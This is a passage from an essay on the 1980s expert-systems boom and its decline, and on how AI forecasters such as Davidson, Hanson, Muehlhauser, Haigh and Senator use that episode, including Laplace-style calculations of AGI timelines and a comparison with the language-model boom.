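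In *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, Eom searched the published literature for business systems in use and found records of 440. Of the papers that described them, 97 percent dated from 1986 or later. Most of the published evidence that expert systems worked in business therefore appeared around or after the time the vendors began to fail. The count does not show how many of the 440 were running at any one time. At Gill's rate of loss, a system described in 1988 would have had about a one-in-three chance of lasting until 1993. Harmon estimated that there were several thousand systems in the United States alone, so most systems probably never appeared in print.

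### The decline in attention

In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh charts how often the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems" appeared in a large collection of English texts. At its peak in the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence". Both fell steeply in the 1990s, but "expert systems" fell faster. By 2010 writers were using "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still falling.

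Such a chart lags events, because a book may appear a year or more after its author decides to write it. The peak in print came after the vendors' first losses, so the number of books about the technology in 1988 would have suggested that it was doing well. Haigh also warns that the decline may be mainly American and British. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

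Researchers had begun to drop the label much earlier. Senator counted eight papers with "expert" in the title at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1980, nine in 1982, six in 1983 and two in 1984. The numbers are small, and many other papers described expert systems under different titles. In 1989 the association started a separate conference for applications already in use, and from then on the label no longer appeared in the titles of papers at the research conference. The new conference shows how long people who built working programs kept using it.

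| Year | Papers on applications in use | "Expert" in title | "Knowledge" in title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

If no title contained both words, one or the other appeared in the titles of 40 percent of the papers in 1989, 69 percent in 1993 and 28 percent in 1996. Builders therefore stayed interested several years longer than investors did. Harmon had predicted that almost everyone would be saying "knowledge-based systems" by the end of 1990. His prediction doesn't match the titles from 1991, though it briefly matches those from 1992.

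Part of the apparent decline was a change of name. Johnson and colleagues reported in 1988 that vendors had learned to avoid the "AI turn off" and were presenting their products as practical software tools. Lucid, the leading supplier of Lisp for ordinary workstations, deliberately avoided both "AI" and "expert systems". Counts of these terms therefore exaggerate how much of the technology disappeared.

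### Why databases lasted

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store records in linked tables and let users ask for data without knowing how the computer has arranged it. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and laboratories then built impressive prototypes. Start-ups with close ties to universities sold both as general software, and the inventors of both won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. The database companies thrived, and the best known, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

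Haigh's explanation is that most companies struggled to develop the skills to use expert-system software. They had bought it to automate expertise but then had to hire new experts to maintain it. A shortage of AI specialists had also pushed up wages.

Shells were harder to fill than databases, which are also empty when customers buy them, so emptiness alone can't have held shells back. A bank already records every payment in order to do business, and its clerks can enter those records without being interviewed about how they think. An expert system's rules weren't written down until somebody got them out of an expert, and the bank could operate without them. A database also serves many departments, whereas each set of rules usually served one.

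Senator adds that in a large organisation the database is the core technology. Several agents may each handle part of the same airline booking over several days, so the shared record matters more than any one person's expertise. An expert system that could not read and update that record was of little use. This helps to explain why mainframe tools did best in Harmon's figures. The comparison is only one case, and the two technologies differed in many other ways, but it shows that poor timing or weak demand for business software cannot account for the failure of the shells.

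### Rules inside ordinary software

Johnson and colleagues had described, and rejected, a pessimistic forecast that ordinary programming tools would absorb expert systems as "little more than an optional extra facility". Something close to that happened. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems. Neuron Data rewrote its shell in C++ and by the end of the 1990s was selling it as software for "business rules". The company eventually became part of Fair Isaac, according to Software Memories. NASA's CLIPS also spread widely, and companies built it into their own products.

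A rule from Harmon's review of Aion's shell shows what kind of knowledge survived. In plain words, it reads: IF a customer's credit limit is above $10,000 and the customer pays within 30 days, THEN raise the limit by $5,000. This is a policy that a manager can set and later change, so no specialist has to struggle to put it into words. Production rules suit such policies because a company can see, check and alter them without rewriting the rest of the program. MYCIN's builders had tried to capture harder knowledge, the judgment of people who could not easily say how they reached it, and that kind mostly did not survive.

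Some expert systems did well once their makers stopped drawing attention to the technology. Ask Dan was an expert system for personal computers that helped people prepare their tax returns, and *Business Week* ranked it first in its field two years in a row. From 1990 another company sold it as Tax Cut for $79.95. Harmon argued that nobody wants to buy a tax program because it is an expert system; they want one that is better than its rivals.

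### Who paid for the next round

The self-funding indicator gives different results for users and vendors. Digital's savings from XCON paid for the staff who extended it, and DuPont's small systems probably repaid their cost several times over. But the companies that used the systems kept these gains, apart from the fees they paid vendors, and those fees did not cover the cost of new products.

The vendors kept needing outside money. Inference raised about $30 million of venture capital over at least eight rounds. The Carnegie Group, which had not yet made an annual profit by 1989, formed an alliance in 1990 with four of its shareholders, Digital, Ford, Texas Instruments and the telephone company US West, to develop its next product. Four of AICorp's customers, among them DuPont and two insurers, had put up money to develop its mainframe shell, but the company still needed the $21.4 million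 it raised from investors in 1990.

Consulting did support the vendors, and in one case it paid for a new product. In 1990 a research group inside Inference's consulting unit began work on case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up similar past problems and their solutions, and so needs far fewer rules from experts. This work led to a program for customer-service call centres that was easy to install and had an obvious market. In 1995 Inference went public on the strength of that product and moved ART, the rule-based shell it had built its business on, into a separate company.

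## How forecasters and historians use the episode (1993–2026)

After the boom ended, people who forecast AI began to use it as evidence. Some count it as one in a series of false alarms. Others think it has little bearing on the most important forecasts today, which are about machines as capable as people at almost everything. Much depends on whether a new period began in 1980. If it did, the earlier failures are weak evidence about what came after. If not, the expert-systems years were only part of an effort under way since the 1950s.

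### How a start date enters a forecast

Tom Davidson made the start date an explicit input in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on the risks of advanced AI. He wanted to estimate when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He took an outside view, forecasting from how similar efforts had turned out rather than from the details of AI research. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived.

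The simplest way to forecast from so little is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening every year, and that at the start every value of that chance is equally plausible. After *n* years without the event, the chance for the next year is 1 / (*n* + 2). For AI, the rule implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, so Davidson replaced the 50 percent with a first-year chance, *f*, that the forecaster has to choose and defend.

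After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then 1 / (1/*f* + *n*). To get the chance over several years, one multiplies the chances of failing in each. Nearly everything in that product cancels, and the chance of success within the next *m* years comes to

*m* / (1/*f* + *n* − 1 + *m*).

The formula is easier to follow if 1/*f* − 1 is read as a number of imaginary years of failure. A forecaster who starts with *f* = 1/300 reasons as if the field had already failed for 299 years. The chance of success is the number of years ahead, divided by the total of imaginary, real and future years. (Davidson also lets the forecaster change how quickly failures lower the chance. The formula uses his usual setting.)

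The start date determines *n*. Davidson calls it the regime start-time, and treats failures before it as very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. His usual choice was 1956, but he also tried 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. His "regime" is a narrower idea than a period of stable progress, but if expert systems had started a new kind of progress in 1980, a forecaster would have had good reason to start counting again from that year.

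### Two counts for a forecaster in 1986

Suppose a forecaster in 1986 wanted to estimate the chance of AGI within ten years. The inputs here are illustrative, and nobody is known to have made this calculation at the time.

A sceptic counts 30 failed years since 1956 and uses *f* = 1/300, Davidson's central estimate for AI, which gives 10 / (300 + 30 − 1 + 10), or about 3 percent. An enthusiast who thinks expert systems changed everything counts only the six years since 1980 and uses *f* = 1/50, which gives 10 / (50 + 6 − 1 + 10), or about 15 percent. A forecaster who gives the new regime 30 percent credence takes the weighted average, about 7 percent.

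The enthusiast changed two inputs at once. The next table separates them.

| First-year chance | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 50 | 11.2% | 15.4% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 24.4% | 58.8% |

When the first-year chance *f* is low, the start date hardly matters, because adding 6 or 30 real years to 299 imaginary ones barely changes the estimate. Most of the gap between the sceptic and the enthusiast comes from *f*. A new start date matters mainly because a person who believes in it usually also believes that the goal has become easier, which needs a separate argument. The enthusiast's first-year chance of 1 in 50 implies an even chance of AGI within 49 years, and Davidson thought a higher first-year chance would be difficult to justify.

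His own estimates of *f* came from comparisons with other fields. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and eventually did, in a median time of 75 years. He then lowered his estimate because the list leaves out failures. A comparison with mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

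The input is also easy to get wrong. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-year chance, *f*, as 4 percent, but that is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year. With *f* at 4 percent, the sceptic of 1986 would have got 16 percent instead of 3 percent.

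### Why waiting settles so little

Thirty years without AGI after 1986 do little to decide between the sceptic and the enthusiast. Davidson recommends that anyone unsure between several rules shift weight each year toward the ones under which the lack of AGI is least surprising. The sceptic's inputs gave a 92 percent chance of a wait that long, and the enthusiast's gave 65 percent. A forecaster who began with 30 percent credence in the new regime would therefore lower it only to about 23 percent.

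Direct evidence would lower the forecaster's credence in a new regime much faster than the absence of AGI. Suppose that by 1990 the forecaster had learned that the leading vendors had lost money, that DARPA had given up on a general-purpose shell, and that every new subject still needed its own interviews. If the forecaster thought this news five times as likely without a new regime, the credence would fall from 30 percent to 8 percent. The absence of AGI alone would take about 1,340 years to have the same effect. The factor of five is a guess, but even a factor of two would lower the credence to 18 percent, a larger drop than thirty years without AGI would cause.

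Deciding whether a new period has begun therefore depends mostly on the six regime indicators. Davidson deliberately excluded this kind of evidence, leaving out everything about the methods and achievements of AI research, and offered his result as a starting point for people to adjust.

Investment does affect his estimate in another way. In one version, each trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, so a rapidly growing field gets more trials per year. For the 1980s, this makes it hard to decide whom to count. A knowledge engineer who wrote rules for approving credit-card purchases worked in AI but was not trying to build a general intelligence, so counting thousands of such people would raise the estimated chance of AGI for no good reason.

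### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

The length of a trial looks arbitrary, since research doesn't restart each January, but it matters a great deal under Laplace's rule. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99 percent with one-month trials, 91 percent with one-year trials and 83 percent with two-year trials.

Davidson's answer is to choose the length of a trial and the first-trial chance together, so that they imply a sensible probability over a longer period. The enthusiast believes AGI has an even chance of arriving within 49 years, or 588 months. With monthly trials, this requires a first-trial chance of 1 in 589, and the forecast for the ten years after 1986 is 120 / (589 + 72 − 1 + 120), or 15.4 percent, the same as before. The "first trial" is then only a convenient way to record how hard the task seemed at the outset, though the forecaster still has to judge that difficulty.

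A more serious objection is that the odds of success in research change from year to year. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so any effort has almost no chance of complete success in its first years. Davidson accepts this, and he compared his simple version with versions in which developers must complete several tasks, in any order or one after another. When a multi-task version and the simple version gave the same chance of success over the first hundred years, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other after a few decades.

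That reply is a better defence of the sceptic's count than of the enthusiast's. In 1986 the effort that began in 1956 was thirty years old, but the supposed new regime was only six. If the new regime needed its own series of steps, 15 percent was too high for its first decade and a half.

A forecaster in 1986 who knew the field could also have ruled out AGI in the next few years. XCON could not do a salesperson's job at the same company without another long project, so there was no reason to expect AGI in 1987. Ruling out AGI until 1991 would have cut the combined estimate for the ten years from 7 percent to about 3 percent. Davidson made a similar adjustment to his main forecast, an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Assuming that none would appear by 2025 cut it to 4.6 percent.

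### Hanson and the recurring boom

The economist Robin Hanson took part in the boom. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he recalls reading an article by Doug Lenat in about 1983, leaving a doctorate in physics at the University of Chicago and going to Silicon Valley to work on AI at Lockheed.

By about 1986 Hanson was disillusioned enough to write a parable. A prospector brings a large nugget to the capital of a kingdom short of gold. A task force warns the king that his enemies will get rich unless he spends heavily, so he sets up a gold centre staffed by scholars who have never prospected. They buy expensive bulldozers and dig in a field they chose because it is flat and near a freeway. When they find nothing, they decide to research better tools, and build demonstration hills filled with polished gold bars near the castle. Eventually the king stops funding them. Hanson added a postscript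 that there really was gold in the hills.

In the parable, the goal was sound but people spent the money badly. Hanson later concluded more broadly that such booms have come every few decades for centuries, each with loud predictions that machines would soon put everyone out of work, while machines have replaced people at a slow and fairly steady rate. He suggests the rate may be slow and steady because jobs differ enormously in how good a machine must be to do them, so even exponential improvement lets machines take over only a few more jobs each year.

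In 2019 Hanson extended the argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with a group that studies AI forecasts. He said that people in each boom had pointed mainly to impressive demonstrations, and that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that had caused the latest excitement, was in line with seventy years of earlier surprises. He also argued that innovation comes mostly in many small steps. As evidence, he said that the best locomotives of each period improved fairly smoothly, and that the most-cited papers in every academic field account for only a small part of all citations. If progress is that smooth and the goal is far away, he said, the chance of reaching it next year is much lower than if the chance were the same every year. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century off.

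His argument about demonstrations fits the 1980s well. XCON's early success and MYCIN's scores were real, but they gave little indication of the cost of the next system. His explanation for slow job losses is less secure because it requires jobs to be spread evenly across many levels of difficulty, and he gives no measurement of that. If many jobs needed about the same level of ability, machines could replace few people for decades and then a great many at once.

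The set of past booms is also hard to define. In the interview, Hanson lists booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, the 1990s and the present, but leaves out the 1980s boom, which he had joined. The omission may have been a slip, but a forecaster who reasons from the frequency of booms needs a list that other people could reproduce. The 1930s worries about factory automation are also a poor comparison for expert systems, which investors judged by software sales.

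### Muehlhauser and the missing forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, concluded that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks. He read several histories of the field and traced well-known predictions to their sources. He did this work for the same foundation as Davidson, to test the common argument that people should discount current AI forecasts because past ones were always too optimistic.

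Muehlhauser's best evidence is that a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contained only three from 1971 to 1992, and none of them relied on expert systems. Two were by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched the brain's. Muehlhauser also found sceptical coverage from the time. In a 1984 article in *Fortune*, the prominent AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank argued that the new programs mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

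If he is right, the 1980s boom is an example of a failed market forecast rather than a failed AGI forecast, since hardly anyone forecast AGI. That makes it a weaker reason to doubt AGI forecasts, but no weaker as a warning about revenue projections.

The evidence is more limited than it looks, and Muehlhauser gives some of the reasons himself. The collection has 65 forecasts, and about 70 percent come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Its compilers had ties to the last two groups, and others might have found different forecasts. A search for dated predictions also misses ambitions without dates, such as Lenat's hopes for Cyc and the goals announced for Japan's Fifth Generation project, neither of which gave a year for human-level AI.

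Muehlhauser found no survey of AI researchers' timelines between 1972 and 2005. In the 1972 survey, 27 percent of 67 British and American computer scientists expected human-level AI within 20 years, or by 1992. A forecaster in 1986 who wanted the experts' view would have had to use that 14-year-old survey, which predated the commercial boom.

Muehlhauser's account of the boom's size relies on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says the AI industry grew to "billions of dollars in 1988". Phillips collected market estimates from the time, which put revenue at about $400 million in 1990. Companies' internal spending might explain part of the difference, but a forecaster who took the textbook's figure as sales would greatly overestimate the size of the crash.

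### How many winters were there?

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the winter after the expert-systems boom was AI's only real one, beginning in the late 1980s and lasting about two decades. The usual history includes an earlier winter in the 1970s, but Haigh argues that it never happened, because the research community grew steadily through that decade.

Part of his evidence comes from teaching. The Association for Computing Machinery's 1968 model degree programme listed AI only as an advanced elective. By 1988, one of the association's committees had named AI and robotics among nine core areas of computing. American universities also awarded more than six times as many computer science degrees in 1980–81 as ten years earlier.

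This evidence supports steady growth in the 1970s, but it makes the later winter look milder. AI became a core subject just as the vendors were failing, and a 1991 revision kept it there. Haigh's other sign of winter is that no Turing Award went to AI researchers between 1995 and 2010, but such awards come long after the work they honour. Feigenbaum won his in 1994, after the market for shells had collapsed. The gap may reflect what committees thought of earlier decades more than the state of research at the time.

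Other writers disagree about whether the 1970s included an AI winter. Senator dates a first winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. Britain cut its AI funding after the Lighthill report, and DARPA dropped speech recognition, so at least some researchers lived through one. But Muehlhauser quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". These views can be compatible because they rest on different measures, such as grants, students or excitement.

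Forecasts based on past AI booms depend on how many booms are counted, and Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of how much. If one earlier boom ended in disappointment, the rule gives the next a 1 in 3 chance of turning out differently. With two the chance is 1 in 4, and with four it is 1 in 6. The rule's starting point of 50 percent is no better justified here than it was for AGI, and someone who thinks lasting booms are rare would start lower. So few cases cannot support much confidence either way, and they are not independent, because the same institutions, and often the same people, took part in several of them.

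Haigh's point about neural networks is a problem for anyone who dates regimes by watching the field called AI. The leading AI textbooks of the 1970s and early 1980s almost ignored these networks, which learn from examples rather than hand-written rules, and one dismissed them in two sentences. Researchers revived them in the 1980s under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and this work led to the AI of the 2010s. A forecaster in 1986 who suspected that something new had begun might therefore have been right about the decade but wrong about the method. Six indicators applied to expert systems alone would not have detected the neural-network revival.

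### Senator's three endings

Senator, writing in 2026, compares the expert-systems boom directly with the boom in large language models. He regards both technologies as ways of capturing knowledge. Knowledge engineers wrote the knowledge down by hand, whereas language models learn it from vast amounts of unchecked internet text and store it in a form that people can hardly inspect. Both booms needed special hardware. In the 1980s small firms made it for a few buyers, many of them research laboratories, while some of the world's richest companies make it now.

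The current boom is also larger. At the main American AI conference, the number of papers with language models in their titles rose from 1 in 2022 to 264 in 2025, while the number with "expert" in their titles never exceeded nine in any year. Senator cites corporate AI investment of $252 billion in 2024 and about $1 billion in 1985. After adjusting for inflation, the 2024 figure is more than 80 times as large, though the two figures do not count the same things.

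He proposes that a boom can end in three ways. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated hopes, funding disappears and researchers rename their projects. In realism, the excitement fades slowly as people learn what the technology can do, and it becomes one component among others. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. He says the expert-systems boom ended in disillusionment. He expects and hopes that the language-model boom will end in realism, but does not rule out explosion.

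The scheme is useful for sorting past outcomes but gives a forecaster little help, because Senator attaches no probabilities to the endings and names no early sign that would distinguish them. The endings also overlap. His own account of expert systems ends with rules inside Oracle's databases, which is what he describes as realism. Whether the technology failed depends on whether one looks at 1988 or 1998, and at the vendors or the rules.

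His practical advice is stronger, because the record of the 1980s supports it directly. He recommends starting from a business problem, treating AI as part of a larger system and making modest claims. He also cites an MIT project which found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI trials were failing. The 1980s similarly produced many prototypes and few working systems, but a high failure rate among trials is weak evidence that a boom will end, because trials are cheap and companies run them to find the few that work.

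### The six indicators and language models

On most of the same indicators, the evidence is much stronger for the current boom than it was for expert systems.

Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. XCON's record of daily use at Digital was a better kind of test in one respect, because it involved real work rather than competition problems.

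Generality has changed the most. One language model can translate a letter, write a program and answer questions about chemistry, and nobody had to write rules for these tasks. Developers still pay specialists to write examples and grade answers, but a new subject no longer requires a new program.

For the scaling indicator, the natural input was rules in the 1980s and is computing power and data for language models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add either input or make the model larger. No comparable curve existed for rules. However, the curve predicts only errors on text, not when a model will be able to do a particular job.

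Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better methods cut the computing needed for the same performance 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. That figure excludes the falling price of computing. It also predates today's language models, so it is only a rough guide to them. The equipment for expert systems became cheaper, but the rules did not.

By the figures Senator cites, investment is far larger than it was in the 1980s. Whether AI now funds its own development is harder to judge. Senator also cites a figure that 78 percent of organisations use AI in at least one function, but wide use does not show that customers pay enough to cover that development. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, much of it to train and run new models.

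Some of the investment in AI developers comes from their own suppliers. Microsoft, for example, has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft. In the 1980s, Ford and General Motors owned shares in the firms that sold them expert systems, which made early sales a poor guide to demand. The same caution applies to the revenue of AI companies that invest in and buy from one another today.
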